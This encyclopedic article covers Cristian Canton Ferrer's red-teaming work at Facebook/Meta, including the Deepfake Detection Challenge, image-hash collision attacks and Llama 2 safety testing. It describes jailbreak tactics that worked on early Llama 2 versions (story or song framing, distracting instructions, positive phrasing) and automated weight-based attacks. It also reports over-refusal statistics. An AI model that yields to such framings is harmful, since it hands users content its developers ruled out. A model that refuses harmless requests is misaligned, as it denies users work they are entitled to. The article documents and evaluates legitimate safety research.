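# Cristian Canton Ferrer on red-teaming Meta's generative AI

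## From computer vision to Facebook's AI red team

Cristian Canton Ferrer, usually Cristian Canton in the press, is a Catalan computer-vision researcher who led Facebook's AI red team, the group that attacked the company's own AI systems to find their weaknesses. From 2021, the year Facebook renamed itself Meta, he led engineering for Responsible AI, the company's organisation for fairness, robustness and safety, transparency, and governance. He became closely associated with red teaming at Meta because he spoke for the red team at conferences and to reporters, and co-authored Meta's papers on Llama, its family of language models whose weights outsiders can download.

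The most detailed official account of his career is Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *BSC appoints Cristian Canton as associate director* (2025), which announced the job he left Meta for. The centre credited him with creating the red team in 2020 and called it the industry's first. Other evidence contradicts the date and most likely also the claim that the team was the first.

### Red teaming before AI

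Red teaming means testing a system by acting as its adversary, to find failures before real attackers or users do. During the Cold War, the US military used the term for the enemy side in its war games, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, a 2023 newsletter item. Tech Brew's *How Microsoft and Google use AI red teams to “stress test” their systems* (2022) traces it to Defense Department simulations of the 1960s. Computer security borrowed the term and the practice. A security red team uses the tools and tactics of real intruders to try to break into its own organisation's systems, then reports what worked. Such a test can show that a system is weak but not that it is safe. Shrivastava's 2023 Forbes article, *From Google To Nvidia, Tech Giants Have Hired Hackers To Break AI Models*, cites the security technologist Bruce Schneier's view that the most anyone can say of a computer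 is "we tried and we can't break it".

*Abuses and misuses of AI*, a set of Canton Ferrer's slides from mid-2020 or later, begins with the devil's advocate, the church official who argues against a candidate for sainthood, and with the sixteenth-century pope Sixtus V. It then moves to the Yom Kippur War of 1973 and the "10th man rule", under which one member of a group has to argue against a view that all the others share. In both examples, an organisation assigns someone to disagree with it, not to break into anything, and much of the red-team work Canton Ferrer listed is also persuasion.

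When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, few AI researchers knew of red teaming unless they had worked in the military or in cybersecurity, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) identifies another origin for the public red teaming of generative AI, in hacking and content moderation. Canton came to red teaming from content moderation, and his team was at work at least three years before ChatGPT.

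### Attacking a learned model

Programmers can fix a software bug by finding the faulty lines of code, changing them and running the same test again. A learned model has no such lines to change. An image classifier, for example, is a large set of numerical weights that training adjusts until the model labels most of its examples correctly, without anyone writing rules for what makes a picture show a panda.

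Canton's slides illustrate this with a well-known example from a 2015 paper by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues. A classifier labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The attacker then calculates which direction to shift each pixel to increase the model's error, and shifts them all slightly. The photograph looks the same to a person, but the classifier now labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Canton described this kind of attack as abusing an AI system "to force it to make a calculated mistake".

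The code runs as its programmers wrote it during the attack, so there is no bug to patch. Engineers can retrain the model on the doctored images, but an attacker can then look for other changes that still work. Canton's slides also cover attacks that don't require changing the image. In poisoning, someone tampers with the training data beforehand. Other attacks exploit a dataset's biases, for which Canton used a 2019 study of how object-recognition accuracy varies across the world. If a model is less accurate on pictures from some places, an adversary can exploit that weakness.

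When Microsoft described its own AI red team in August 2023, it named two further differences. AI testers look for harm that ordinary users run into by accident as well as harm that attackers cause on purpose. A generative model may also answer the same prompt differently each time, so a tester who fails once has to try again. The second difference mattered less in Facebook's early work because an image classifier normally gives the same picture the same score.

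### From motion capture to harmful content

Canton trained in computer vision and had no training in security. *Human Motion Capture with Scalable Body Models* (Canton Ferrer, 2009), his doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Catalonia in Barcelona, is about recovering the pose of a human body from the images of several cameras. He used Monte Carlo techniques, which generate many random candidate solutions and favour those that fit the evidence best.

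From 2009 to 2012 he was a lead engineer at Vicon, a motion-capture company in Oxford, where he applied computer vision to visual effects for films. He spent the next four years at Microsoft Research, in Redmond and in Cambridge, working on large-scale computer vision and machine learning. These dates come from UPC School's *Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence for Good* (2018), the notice of a talk he gave in Barcelona, and match those in UPF's *Cristian Canton Ferrer*, a later biography from Pompeu Fabra University. Ara's *Cristian Canton*, a 2025 newspaper interview, quotes him as saying he left for the United States in 2009. That conflicts with his years in Oxford, and perhaps the English version combines two moves.

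He joined Facebook in 2016, in the Community Integrity division, which dealt with harmful content, misinformation and manipulated media. Child safety and terrorism were particular concerns, according to the Barcelona centre. A platform of Facebook's size relies on content filters, which are models that detect posts that break its rules, to deal with such material. By December 2018 Canton was leading the computer vision team for objectionable and harmful content, which built filters to detect and remove offensive images, and he later ran a team that attacked filters. He also worked on media forensics, the detection of manipulated pictures and video, while at Community Integrity.

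### What the red team did

Canton told a congress in Catalonia that attackers were increasingly trying to "confuse and bypass" machine learning, the technology centre Eurecat reported. He explained that his team tested and stressed Facebook's own systems to find blind spots and stay ahead of those attackers. Mike Schroepfer, then the chief technology officer, described the group in a 2020 post on Facebook's technology site as "the team charged with thinking like the bad guys".

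Accounts of the team's early targets differ in emphasis. Shrivastava wrote about filters for hate speech, nudity, misinformation and deepfakes, which are video, images or audio made or altered with AI so that a person appears to do or say something they did not. RSA Conference's speaker biography, *Cristian Canton*, emphasises weaknesses related to misinformation and election interference, as does the Barcelona centre. Canton's slides suggest how both fit the work of one team. He divided the field into abuses and misuses of AI, and anyone trying to interfere in an election could use both. An abuse is an attack on an AI system, such as a doctored picture that slips past a filter. In an example he labelled as real, a classifier rated content objectionable with 99% confidence and then rated it safe with 95%. A misuse turns a working AI system to a harmful end, and here he showed computer-generated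 faces that had been used as profile pictures for fake social media accounts.

The field was so wide that the team had to choose what to work on, and Canton proposed ranking risks by multiplying severity by likelihood. Severity covered money, leaked data, damage to reputation, harm to people, and the cost and speed of a repair. Likelihood depended on how easily an attacker could discover the weakness, what an attack would cost, and whether anyone had a motive. He gave no numbers, so the formula helps rank risks but doesn't measure them. He said the team also had to imagine worst cases, gather experts on every part of the real system, and convince the people responsible for a product that the worst case deserved their attention. He left defenses to the blue team.

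In practice, the red team's work overlapped with defence. RSA Conference's *Stefan Hermanek*, the biography of the team's product manager, describes his work as finding, measuring and improving the robustness of Facebook's integrity systems. Schroepfer recalled that the idea for a public contest to build better deepfake detectors came from a meeting with the team.

The team also ran "risk-a-thons", internal events at which, in Shrivastava's account, hackers tried to get past the content filters. Canton's slides list what participants could try against a deepfake detector:

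- generalization attacks, which exploit a detector's trouble with material unlike what it learned from;
- adversarial noise, the method of the panda picture;
- attacks through sub-populations, such as people with burns, vitiligo or other skin conditions;
- make-up, scarves and hats.

Half of the attacks on this list require no mathematics. A scarf is cheap, and by Canton's formula a cheap attack is a likely one. The sub-population attacks are also a fairness problem, because a detector that fails on people with vitiligo fails them whether or not an attacker is involved. Neither Canton nor Shrivastava gave results, so it is unclear how many attacks succeeded or how many of the vulnerabilities Facebook fixed.

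According to his biography, Hermanek led the "inaugural AI Red Table", an event Facebook hosted for AI red team practitioners from industry and academia. The biography is undated, but it lists his employer as Facebook, which suggests it was written before the company changed its name in late 2021. It doesn't include who attended or what they discussed. Canton's own RSA Conference biography is later, since it lists him as a director at Meta, and it doesn't name a session.

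### When the team began, and whether it was the first

*The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset* (Dolhansky, Howes et al., 2019) is the strongest evidence against 2020 as the founding year. The paper released the first data for the deepfake contest in October 2019. Its five authors, with Canton listed last, share the affiliation "AI Red Team, Facebook AI", so the team already existed under that name and Canton was in it.

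Schroepfer's recollection places the AI red team a few months earlier. In his Facebook post, written after the contest's results came out in June 2020, he said that he had met the team "last Spring" and that they decided on the contest at that meeting. He must have meant the spring of 2019 rather than 2020, because the contest was already public in September 2019, when Fortune (2019) quoted him about it. He may have used the team's later name for an earlier group, though the October byline leaves little time for a renaming.

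In Forbes, Shrivastava likewise wrote that Meta's team "was founded in 2019". Joanna Bitton, an engineer who calls herself an original member, has worked on Responsible AI for more than five years, according to her conference biography on InfoconDB. That would fit a 2019 start if she wrote the biography around 2024, but it is undated and so adds little evidence.

The notice for Canton's talk of 18 December 2018 describes his job in some detail and does not mention a red team. This is only weak evidence that the team did not yet exist, because Pompeu Fabra's biography, written years after he had led the team, also leaves it out. Early 2019 is the best estimate for the team's start, and 2020 is too late. The Barcelona centre may have been referring to a reorganisation or change of title, but that is a guess.

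The claim that Canton "created" the team is harder to check. Schroepfer wrote in 2020 that Canton led it. The RSA Conference biography says he was "supporting" it, which apparently means managing, since the next sentence says he "also managed" other teams. Only the Barcelona centre calls him the team's creator, in an announcement introducing its new director, and the centre had no first-hand knowledge of Facebook in 2019. The claim is still plausible, because he was the senior name on the team's paper within months of its start.

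The claim to be first in the industry conflicts with the dates given for Microsoft's team. Microsoft wrote in 2023 that it had established its AI Red Team in 2018, and the team's founder, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, gave the same year in a column for SC Media. Shrivastava's article also has Siva Kumar starting the team five years before September 2023. These accounts are all retrospective and probably all go back to Microsoft, so they are weaker evidence than a byline printed at the time. Tech Brew dated the red teams at Microsoft, Meta and Google together, "since 2019", which would mean they started at about the same time. No source apart from the Barcelona centre puts Facebook ahead, and the centre's own date of 2020 would put Facebook further behind.

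The companies meant different things by an AI red team. Microsoft's team tried to hijack or steal models, while the Google programme that Tech Brew described checked, for instance, whether an image classifier worked equally well on all skin tones. Facebook may well have been the first to set up a team of this name to test a social network's content filters. But the Barcelona centre did not make that narrower claim, and the evidence supports little more than Shrivastava's phrase, "early to the game".

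### Responsible AI from 2021

In 2021 Canton moved up to Responsible AI. The Org, a site that compiles company profiles, lists him as head of engineering there from November. The organisation already existed when he joined. Meta wrote in March 2021 that it had set up an interdisciplinary Responsible AI team "several years ago", and Facebook had already arranged the work under five headings: privacy and security, fairness and inclusion, robustness and safety, transparency and control, and accountability and governance. Red teaming fits best under robustness and safety, so his old specialty became one part of a much wider job.

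Sources give him different titles from then on. The RSA Conference biography describes him as engineering head of Responsible AI and lists the red team as a past role, while Pompeu Fabra describes him as head of the whole organisation. In September 2023, Shrivastava's article still called him head of Facebook's AI red team but also, in the caption to a quotation, engineering lead of Responsible AI. He may have held both jobs for a time, or the reporter may have used the title that suited an article about red teams.

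## The Deepfake Detection Challenge and related papers

The AI red team's first large public project was a contest to build software that recognises deepfakes. Facebook AI (2019) announced the Deepfake Detection Challenge that September with Microsoft, academics from six universities and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition whose steering committee oversaw the contest. Facebook put in more than $10 million. Canton led the project, according to Facebook AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge launches with new dataset and Kaggle site* (2019).

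Mike Schroepfer told reporters, including Engadget, that he was frustrated that researchers put much more effort into making better deepfakes than into detecting them. He did not think deepfakes were a big problem on Facebook yet, but he wanted detectors ready in case they became one. Shared data and public rankings had already sped up other parts of AI. The announcement cited ImageNet, the image benchmark behind much of the progress in computer vision, but deepfake detection had nothing comparable. Canton said research depended on "large-scale, close-to-reality, useful, and freely available datasets", and that "Since that resource didn't exist, we've had to create it from scratch."

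### Making the fakes

Most earlier datasets took faces from YouTube without people's consent. They also contained few people, so a detector trained on them may learn those faces instead of the signs of manipulation. Facebook hired actors who agreed to have their faces altered. For the preview dataset of October 2019, Dolhansky and colleagues swapped faces among 66 actors using two methods. They did not tell entrants what the methods were, just as developers outside a contest aren't told which tool a forger used.

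*The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020), again with Canton as last author, describes the full version of the dataset. To resemble what people post on social media, 3,426 actors recorded about 38 days of footage, indoors and outdoors and without professional lighting. Only 960 of the actors appear in the finished dataset because time and computing power ran short.

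The team made most of the fakes with an autoencoder, the design behind most public deepfakes. Its single encoder compresses a picture of either person's face and learns what the two have in common, such as pose and lighting. Each of its two decoders learns to rebuild one person's face from the compressed version. To make a swap, the forger encodes a frame of the first person and runs it through the second person's decoder, which produces the second person's face in the first person's pose. Every pair of people needs its own model, and each model takes about a day to train on one graphics processor, so the team paired actors who looked alike and trained 6,683 models. It also used several other methods, including some that gave poor results, because many real forgers put in little effort.

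| Set | Ten-second clips | Share of fakes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 119,154 | 84% | Facebook's actors |
| Public test | 4,000 | 50% | Facebook's actors, none of them in the training set |
| Black-box test | 10,000 | 50% | Half from further actors, half from the internet |

According to Facebook's announcements, the training set had 115,000 clips. Entrants never received the clips in either test set, but a public leaderboard showed their models' scores on the first. Scores on the second, called the black-box or private test set in the contest papers, determined the prizes.

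The team altered about 79% of the actors' clips in both test sets, for example by blurring them, rotating them or laying text over the picture. It used some alterations only in the black-box set, including two social media face filters, a dog mask and a flower crown. The flower crown was harder for detectors to handle, though it covers only part of the forehead while the dog mask covers the nose and mouth. The team also put the logo of YouTube deepfake channels on genuine videos only, to catch any model that had learned to treat the logo as a sign of a fake.

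### How the contest scored entries

For each clip, a model gave a probability that the clip was fake. The contest ranked models by log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. A clip's loss is 0.11 if p is 90% and 2.30 if p is 10%, so log loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A model that answers 50% every time scores 0.69. About 40% of the submissions did worse than that on the black-box set.

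Log loss is enough to rank entrants, but it doesn't show how useful a detector would be on Facebook, where deepfakes were very rare. Both dataset papers propose a second measure for this, weighted precision:

wP = TP / (TP + α × FP)

TP is the number of fakes the detector catches, FP is the number of genuine videos it wrongly flags, and α is how many times more common genuine videos are in reality than in the test. Suppose a detector catches 90 of 100 fakes and wrongly flags 10 of 100 genuine clips. Its ordinary precision is 90%. If α is 100, the 10 false alarms count as 1,000 and its weighted precision is about 8%. The papers used an α of 100, far below the 40 million that the preview paper suggested might be realistic. At 40 million, nearly every alarm would be false. The organisers still ranked entries by log loss, because weighted precision was very small and noisy.

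### Why 82% became 65%

The contest drew 2,114 participants, who submitted 35,109 models, according to Facebook AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020). The top model on the public set, which Facebook did not name, scored 82.56%. Selim Seferbekov, a machine-learning engineer, had the best score on the black-box set, 65.18%, with a model that had ranked fourth on the public set. The runner-up had ranked 37th there.

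Facebook called both figures accuracy, and Kahn (2020), in *Facebook contest shows just how hard it is to detect deepfakes*, reported that the best algorithm was right 65% of the time. That is probably a misreading. Seferbekov's log loss was 0.42798, and e to the power of −0.42798 is 0.6518, which matches the published percentage to the last digit. Facebook seems to have converted the log loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the correct answers. The share of clips it labelled correctly may have been quite different. On a test set that is half fakes, guessing scores 50% on either measure.

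Nearly all of the drop came from the internet videos in the black-box set. The public set contained only clips that Facebook had made, mostly with the methods used for the training data. Facebook had also made half of the black-box set. On that half, Seferbekov's log loss was 0.198, or 82% by the same conversion, so new actors and filters had little effect on his model's performance. On the internet half, his log loss was 0.66, or about 52%. The average of the two halves is roughly 0.43, or 65%. NTechLab, which finished third, had the lowest log loss of the five winners on Facebook's clips and the highest on internet clips, where it scored slightly worse than a model that always answers 50%.

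The best model still did better than chance on internet videos. By another measure in the full dataset paper, it gave a random fake a higher score than a random genuine clip about 73% of the time. But it made some of its mistakes with high confidence, which log loss penalises heavily. Dolhansky and colleagues concluded that training on their data generalises to real deepfakes. That is true in a weak sense, but the model was not accurate enough to be used to remove videos automatically.

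Schroepfer added to the confusion by telling reporters that "the winning models were 82 percent accurate", a line that VentureBeat also quoted. That figure was the best score on the public set.

### Disputes about the contest, and detection since

The team All Faces Are Real led the preliminary standings, ahead of Seferbekov, until Facebook disqualified the top two entries for using outside data that the rules did not allow. The team had taken faces from YouTube videos with a licence that permits commercial reuse. Facebook asked for permission from the individuals shown, which the team had no way of getting, according to Synced's *Facebook and Kaggle Face Backlash After Disqualifying Apparent ‘Deepfake Detection Challenge’ Winner* (2020). Facebook had obtained this kind of consent from its own actors, but the rules for entrants had been unclear. Seferbekov had asked about YouTube videos during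 the contest, and his question went unanswered for three months. All Faces Are Real appears seventh in the final ranking, probably with the second of the two models each team could enter.

Biometric Update made a broader criticism in *Some surprising questions, fewer insights after Deepfake Detection Challenge*, finding "few if any unique or actionable insights" in the results. Nobody could say why models that did well on the public set failed on the other. None of the winners used digital forensics, such as examining the traces a camera leaves in a file, and it was unclear whether they had rejected these methods or did not know about them.

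According to *Accuracy Eludes Competitors in Facebook Deepfake Detection Challenge*, Facebook spokesperson Kristina Milian said at the time that the low scores confirmed that detecting unfamiliar kinds of deepfake was "still a hard and open research problem". Schroepfer called the contest a success because it had produced a baseline. He said that nine months earlier, anyone looking for a good deepfake detector to download would not have found one.

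The critics were right that the contest didn't produce a dependable detector or explain what was different about the internet videos, but it was more useful to researchers. *KoDF* (2021), a paper on a rival Korean dataset, says that more research on deepfakes followed the contest. It counts the contest's dataset as one of two milestones in the field, though it also notes flaws in the dataset.

To collect a prize, winners also had to publish their code, which forgers could then study, a familiar problem in security. Schroepfer told Kahn that, partly for this reason, Facebook would borrow ideas from the winning model but not run the same software. Before the release, researchers at Oxford, the National University of Singapore and the Technical University of Munich attacked the winning models to find what would make them raise false alarms or miss fakes. Partnership on AI's *A Report on the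 Deepfake Detection Challenge* recommended giving journalists and fact-checkers better access to detectors while keeping detectors away from forgers, which seems hard to do with a published model.

Work in 2025 and 2026 suggests that the gap between test data and real videos is still a central problem. WITNESS (2025), a civil-society group that had a seat on the contest's steering committee, urged developers to use diverse data, update their tools regularly and explain results clearly, so that detectors work in practice. Identity Week covered a newer British contest, also called the Deepfake Detection Challenge, whose backers include the Home Office and the Alan Turing Institute. The research lab IPLAB is running a 2026 contest that tests detectors on images after compression and the kind of processing social networks apply, to bring the test closer to real use. These projects show what their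 organisers think is missing, but they don't measure how much detectors have improved since 2020.

### Retesting the winners by skin tone

Canton's group found one weakness of the winning models only when it compared their errors across groups of people. *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues, 2021) introduced Casual Conversations, a set of more than 45,000 videos of 3,011 paid participants in five American cities. Canton is the last author, and three of his co-authors were in the AI red team at the time. Participants stated their age and gender, and eight raters judged their apparent skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (palest) to type VI (darkest).

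Part of the contest's black-box set came from the same recordings, so the researchers could attach these labels to 4,945 test videos and rescore the five winners for each group. All five had their lowest weighted precision on people with the darkest skin. For Seferbekov's model, it fell from about 24% on type I to under 5% on type VI (converted from the logarithms in the paper).

The false alarms followed the same pattern. All five models labelled the same 38 genuine videos as fake, and half of those showed people with skin types V or VI, who make up about a third of the dataset. Although 38 is a small number, the 246 genuine videos that Seferbekov's model labelled as fake had almost the same split by skin type. The paper suggests that the rest of the contest data may have been less balanced, and notes that entrants had no skin-tone labels to train with.

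Canton's slides had listed sub-populations as one way to get past a deepfake detector, and this study measured such a weakness in the contest's best detectors. The licence forbids using the labels to train models, so the dataset can be used only for testing. Canton was also last author of a 2022 paper on the design of a larger second version, and Stefan Hermanek, the red team's product manager, was a co-author. That paper is listed in the references of *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (2023).

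### Attacks on image matching

Platforms also need to recognise pictures they have already banned. Comparing every upload with every banned picture would be slow, so many systems use a perceptual hash, a short string of bits computed from an image. Unlike a cryptographic hash, it is meant to stay nearly the same when someone resizes or recolours the picture, which also makes it easier to attack.

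In *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions*, Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer (2020) tested whether small changes to a picture could give it exactly the same hash as an unrelated one. An attacker could use this to disguise a banned picture as a harmless one. The paper concentrates on a less obvious danger, poisoning. If a doctored picture gets onto the list of banned images and shares its hash with a harmless picture, the platform will start removing the harmless one.

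An attacker with full knowledge of the system succeeded in at least 94% of attempts on each of nine hash functions, some simple and some built on neural networks. Partial knowledge was often enough too. Random pictures, by comparison, almost never collide. But collisions made for a simple hash rarely worked on a neural one, or vice versa. The same two researchers who carried out the attacks therefore recommend using both kinds of hash together, which they consider more practical than relying on secrecy.

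A later contest tested image matching against a wider range of edits. *Results and findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge* (Papakipos, Tolias and colleagues, 2022) analyses the entries of some 200 participants. Canton is one of fourteen authors, so his part is unclear. Models had to find pictures that were altered copies of images in a collection of a million. In the final round they received 50,000 pictures, of which 10,000 were copies and the rest decoys. As in the deepfake contest, the organisers held back some kinds of edit until the end, because users keep inventing new ones.

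The hardest edits were severe crops and pictures pasted into unrelated ones. Even so, one leading entry found the original about half the time when only 6 to 12% of its area remained. Adversarial noise, as in the panda picture, did relatively little harm because it worked only against the model it was designed for. Dolhansky and Canton's near-perfect results depended on knowing the target model, but the organisers did not know which models the entrants would use.

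The faces, which came from the Deepfake Detection Challenge's data, were harder to match than other pictures, partly because the collection had many near-identical shots of the same person. The collection is still in use, and *Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection* (2026) tests a new method of finding copies on it.

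## Red-teaming Llama 2

An attack on a content filter has a clear result, because the banned picture either gets through or doesn't. A large language model responds to questions on almost any subject, so its developer first has to decide which answers count as failures. Meta faced this problem with Llama 2, which it released in July 2023 for research and commercial use.

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained the models and how more than 350 people tried to make them misbehave. Canton is one of the paper's 68 authors. Most of the names are in alphabetical order, so the byline doesn't show what he contributed.

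### Canton's lecture of September 2023

On 19 September 2023, Canton gave a keynote about Llama 2 at a summer school organised by ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. The venue was the gallery of a ceramics company near Modena, according to *ELLIS Summer School on Large-Scale AI* (2023), a notice from the local university laboratory AImageLab.

In *Responsible AI in the age of GenAI*, Canton spent most of his slides on how Meta built the model and only one on the substance of red teaming. He began that slide by arguing, almost word for word from the Llama 2 paper, that studying problems after they occur is not enough because language models can do so much and learn from such varied data. He then added a line of his own, "Benchmarks do not tell the whole story!", and next wrote that red teaming "allows you to explore the long tails".

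Meta's main safety comparison was a benchmark, a fixed set of questions used to score models, with about 2,000 prompts written to provoke bad answers. A set that size can miss failures in the long tail, the large variety of requests that are each rare. If one prompt in 10,000 exposes a particular failure, a random sample of 2,000 prompts would miss it about 82% of the time. A human tester who suspects a weakness can test for it directly and try variations.

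Benchmarks take up much of the paper and of Canton's own slides, so he was not dismissing them. A fixed test also has an advantage over red teaming because every model gets the same questions. Meta used its 2,000 prompts to compare Llama 2 with ChatGPT and several open models, and found that Llama 2's answers broke the rules about as often as the other models' answers or less often. Meta warned that the comparison probably favoured Llama 2 because the raters applied Meta's own content standards.

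Canton signed the 2023 slides "Head of Responsible AI @ Meta", and AImageLab's notice gives the same title. Forbes called him head of the AI red team that month, but it was most likely using an old title, since his own signature is the best evidence for his main job. He may still have overseen the team. It is less clear whether he ran all of Responsible AI or only its engineering side.

### How Meta tested the model

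The 350 testers were Meta employees, contract workers and people from outside vendors, but Touvron and colleagues did not say how many were in each group. The testers included specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, misinformation, law, civil rights and creative writing. Responsible AI was one of the eleven fields listed, so the work went well beyond Canton's organisation.

Meta gave the testers definitions of the risk categories and only a few examples of risky conversations. Each tester then joined a subteam that focused on one category or one kind of attack. The categories included criminal planning, human trafficking, drugs, sexual content, privacy violations, and health or financial advice that the model was not qualified to give. The attacks included hypothetical questions, misspelled requests and long conversations. After each conversation, the tester recorded which risks it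 involved and rated the degree of risk on a five-point scale.

Some of the most useful findings were about the form of a request. Early models often produced content they would otherwise refuse if the tester asked for a song or a story, or added odd instructions that distracted from the harmful part. Phrasing a harmful request in positive, encouraging language also worked. Slightly later models would label some content inappropriate and then provide it. According to Touvron and colleagues, the latest models no longer did this. A list of banned topics would not have revealed any of these weaknesses, which supports Canton's point about benchmarks.

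Meta fed the results back into training. After each exercise, its researchers analysed the length of the conversations, the risks involved and how serious they were. They then used the conversations as training data in two main ways:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples that pair a risky prompt with a good answer.
- In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several answers to a prompt and pick the best. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, and training then pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

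Meta collected only a few thousand written safety examples before switching entirely to comparisons. The model's safe answers were already more detailed than what the average annotator wrote, so annotators were more useful for judging answers than for writing them.

The testers also checked whether the models could help someone make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Touvron and colleagues described the findings as "marginal" and said Meta had mitigated them. They gave no further details, so readers cannot verify this.

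Outsiders tested Llama 2 in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Semafor's *Why AI companies are turning their chatbots over to hackers* lists Meta among eight companies taking part. Participants earned points for tasks such as getting a chatbot to produce political misinformation or a wrong answer in mathematics. Meta (2023) said in its statement for that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain that more than 2,500 hackers took part, and it counted the event as part of its red teaming of Llama 2. But Meta had released the model the month before, so anything the hackers found could only improve later versions.

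### Counting successful attacks

Meta repeated the red teaming over several months as it produced new versions of the model. To compare them, it used a measure called gamma (γ), the average number of prompts per tester per hour that trigger a violating response, meaning an answer that breaks Meta's safety rules:

γ = successful prompts / (testers × hours)

A lower gamma is better. For the model with 7 billion parameters, the smallest in the family, gamma fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. In 100 tester-hours, testers would find 180 successful prompts at a gamma of 1.8 and 45 at 0.45. The average time to find one rises from 33 minutes to about two and a quarter hours.

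This is a large improvement if the rounds were comparable, but Touvron and colleagues did not report how many testers took part in each round or how long they worked. If the later testers were less skilled, gamma would fall even if the model had not changed. If the same testers returned with more experience, the drop would understate the improvement. A switch to longer conversations can also lower gamma, because they take more time to write. Touvron and colleagues also gave no gamma for the larger models.

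Gamma also does not reflect severity. Bad financial advice and help with a violent crime each count as one success, although the testers had rated the degree of risk and Meta could have used those ratings to weight the count.

Meta also kept the successful prompts from earlier rounds and tried them on each new candidate model, which resisted 90% of them on average. A model can learn to refuse familiar prompts without getting better at handling new ones, so gamma is a better measure of how it handles new prompts, though only the kinds that testers think of.

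Outside researchers later tried attacks that a person would be unlikely to come up with. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) tested 33 models and defences against 18 attack methods, most of them automated. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 had the lowest average rates of successful attack. This is a good result for Meta's safety training as a whole, but it can't show how much red teaming contributed.

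One automated method still succeeded in about 32% of attempts on the smaller model and 30% on the larger. It uses the model's weights to work out which changes to a prompt will make a harmful answer more likely, much as the attacker in the panda example worked out which pixels to shift. Anyone could download Llama 2's weights, so this was a realistic attack. These results are for models from 2023, but they show that a model with a low gamma can still be vulnerable to automated attacks.

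### Safety and usefulness

A model that refused every request would have a gamma of zero but would be useless. Meta's human safety ratings had a similar limitation, because an unhelpful answer that broke no rules did not count as a violation. Falcon, a rival open model, had few violations partly because its answers were often only a sentence or two long. Meta's raters also found its answers less helpful.

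Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024), written for developers who build on its models, concludes that avoiding trade-offs between helpfulness and alignment, meaning adherence to the developer's content rules, is "probably impossible". The guide argues that any system that decides whether content is allowed will make mistakes, and that making it stricter will stop more harmless answers as well as more harmful ones. For example, a question about how a Ponzi scheme works could come from a fraudster or from someone trying to avoid fraud.

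This example had already come up when Meta trained Llama 2. Meta used two reward models, one for safety and one for helpfulness, because the two aims sometimes conflict. An explanation of how Ponzi schemes work scored 0.98 for helpfulness but only 0.21 for safety.

To test whether safety training made the model less helpful, the researchers trained six versions of it. They used the same roughly 900,000 examples of helpful behaviour each time and increased the number of safety examples in steps from none to about 100,000. The average safety score rose sharply, while the average helpfulness score stayed about the same.

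The researchers then counted false refusals, which are refusals to answer harmless requests. They used their ordinary helpfulness prompts and a set of 210 borderline prompts, which were harmless but contained words that made them look dangerous. The false refusal rate rose on both sets as the amount of safety data increased.

| Prompts | Lowest false-refusal rate | Highest false-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
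| Ordinary | 0.006% (1 refusal) | 0.05% (8 refusals) |
| Borderline | 15% (about 32 refusals) | 27% (about 57 refusals) |

So the trade-off exists, but mostly in a small class of requests that barely affects an average. We can't tell from either set how often real users met a false refusal, because that depends on what they asked. The 27% comes from prompts chosen to be difficult, and the classifier that counted the refusals may have mislabeled some responses.

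Many of the refusals were misunderstandings. The model refused to give a recipe for Christmas crack, a sweet, because it mistook it for the drug. In another test, the model had to play a woman who calls pineapple on pizza an abomination and reply to an invitation to go out for a slice. When trained on half of the safety data, it played along and scored 0.81 for helpfulness. When trained on all of the data, it declined and objected to the word "abomination", and the score fell to 0.04. Touvron and colleagues acknowledged that in some cases "our safety tuning goes too far".

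The guide's argument holds for any one model, but it applies better to the question about Ponzi schemes than to the request for a Christmas crack recipe. A model that interprets the recipe request correctly can answer it without any loss of safety. Even a perfect reading of the Ponzi question would not reveal the user's purpose, so the developer has to choose which mistake to risk. Better models should therefore reduce the trade-off but not eliminate it. In its guide, Meta also expects safety to keep improving as models advance.

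In one part of Llama 2's training, Meta generated safer answers by putting an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a prompt, then trained the model to give those answers without the instruction. This led to more false refusals on harmless prompts, and could make good answers vague even on risky ones. Meta therefore used the method only on risky prompts, and kept the new answer only if the safety reward model scored it higher than the old one.

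### Objections to red teaming

People often complain that red teaming has no agreed definition. Touvron and colleagues used the term both for the exercises with 350 people and for the routine work of annotators who wrote risky prompts as training data. Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2023) defines it as "a systematic effort to identify model vulnerabilities or emergent risks" by crafting prompts. In a blog post, the chipmaker NVIDIA described it as manual, creative and playful work by people who "embrace the chaotic and unknown", whereas Mazeika and colleagues use the term for automated attacks.

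A loose term does little harm if the developer reports what the testers did. Meta reported more than many such claims would require, including the risk categories, the kinds of attack and a measure of progress. But it left out the hours worked, and without them a reader can't judge how thorough the testing was, since the 350 testers could have spent an afternoon on the task or several months.

Mazeika and colleagues make the more practical objection that people working by hand cannot explore the full range of rare cases, which is the job Canton gave red teaming in his slide. Human testers are good at discovering a new kind of weakness, such as the effect of positive language, but they can't try every variation of it. Automated methods can run far more variations, though someone still has to decide which harms to look for. NVIDIA similarly holds that the parts of red teaming that can be automated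 are often most useful for giving human testers ideas.

Another criticism is that red teaming treats safety as a technical property of the model and neglects the people and products around it. The Llama 2 tests are open to this criticism because they examined the model's answers in English, although the testers also wrote prompts in other languages, and because most of the products that would use the model did not exist yet. Touvron and colleagues made a similar point about benchmarks, writing that judging the effect on people would require studying finished products.

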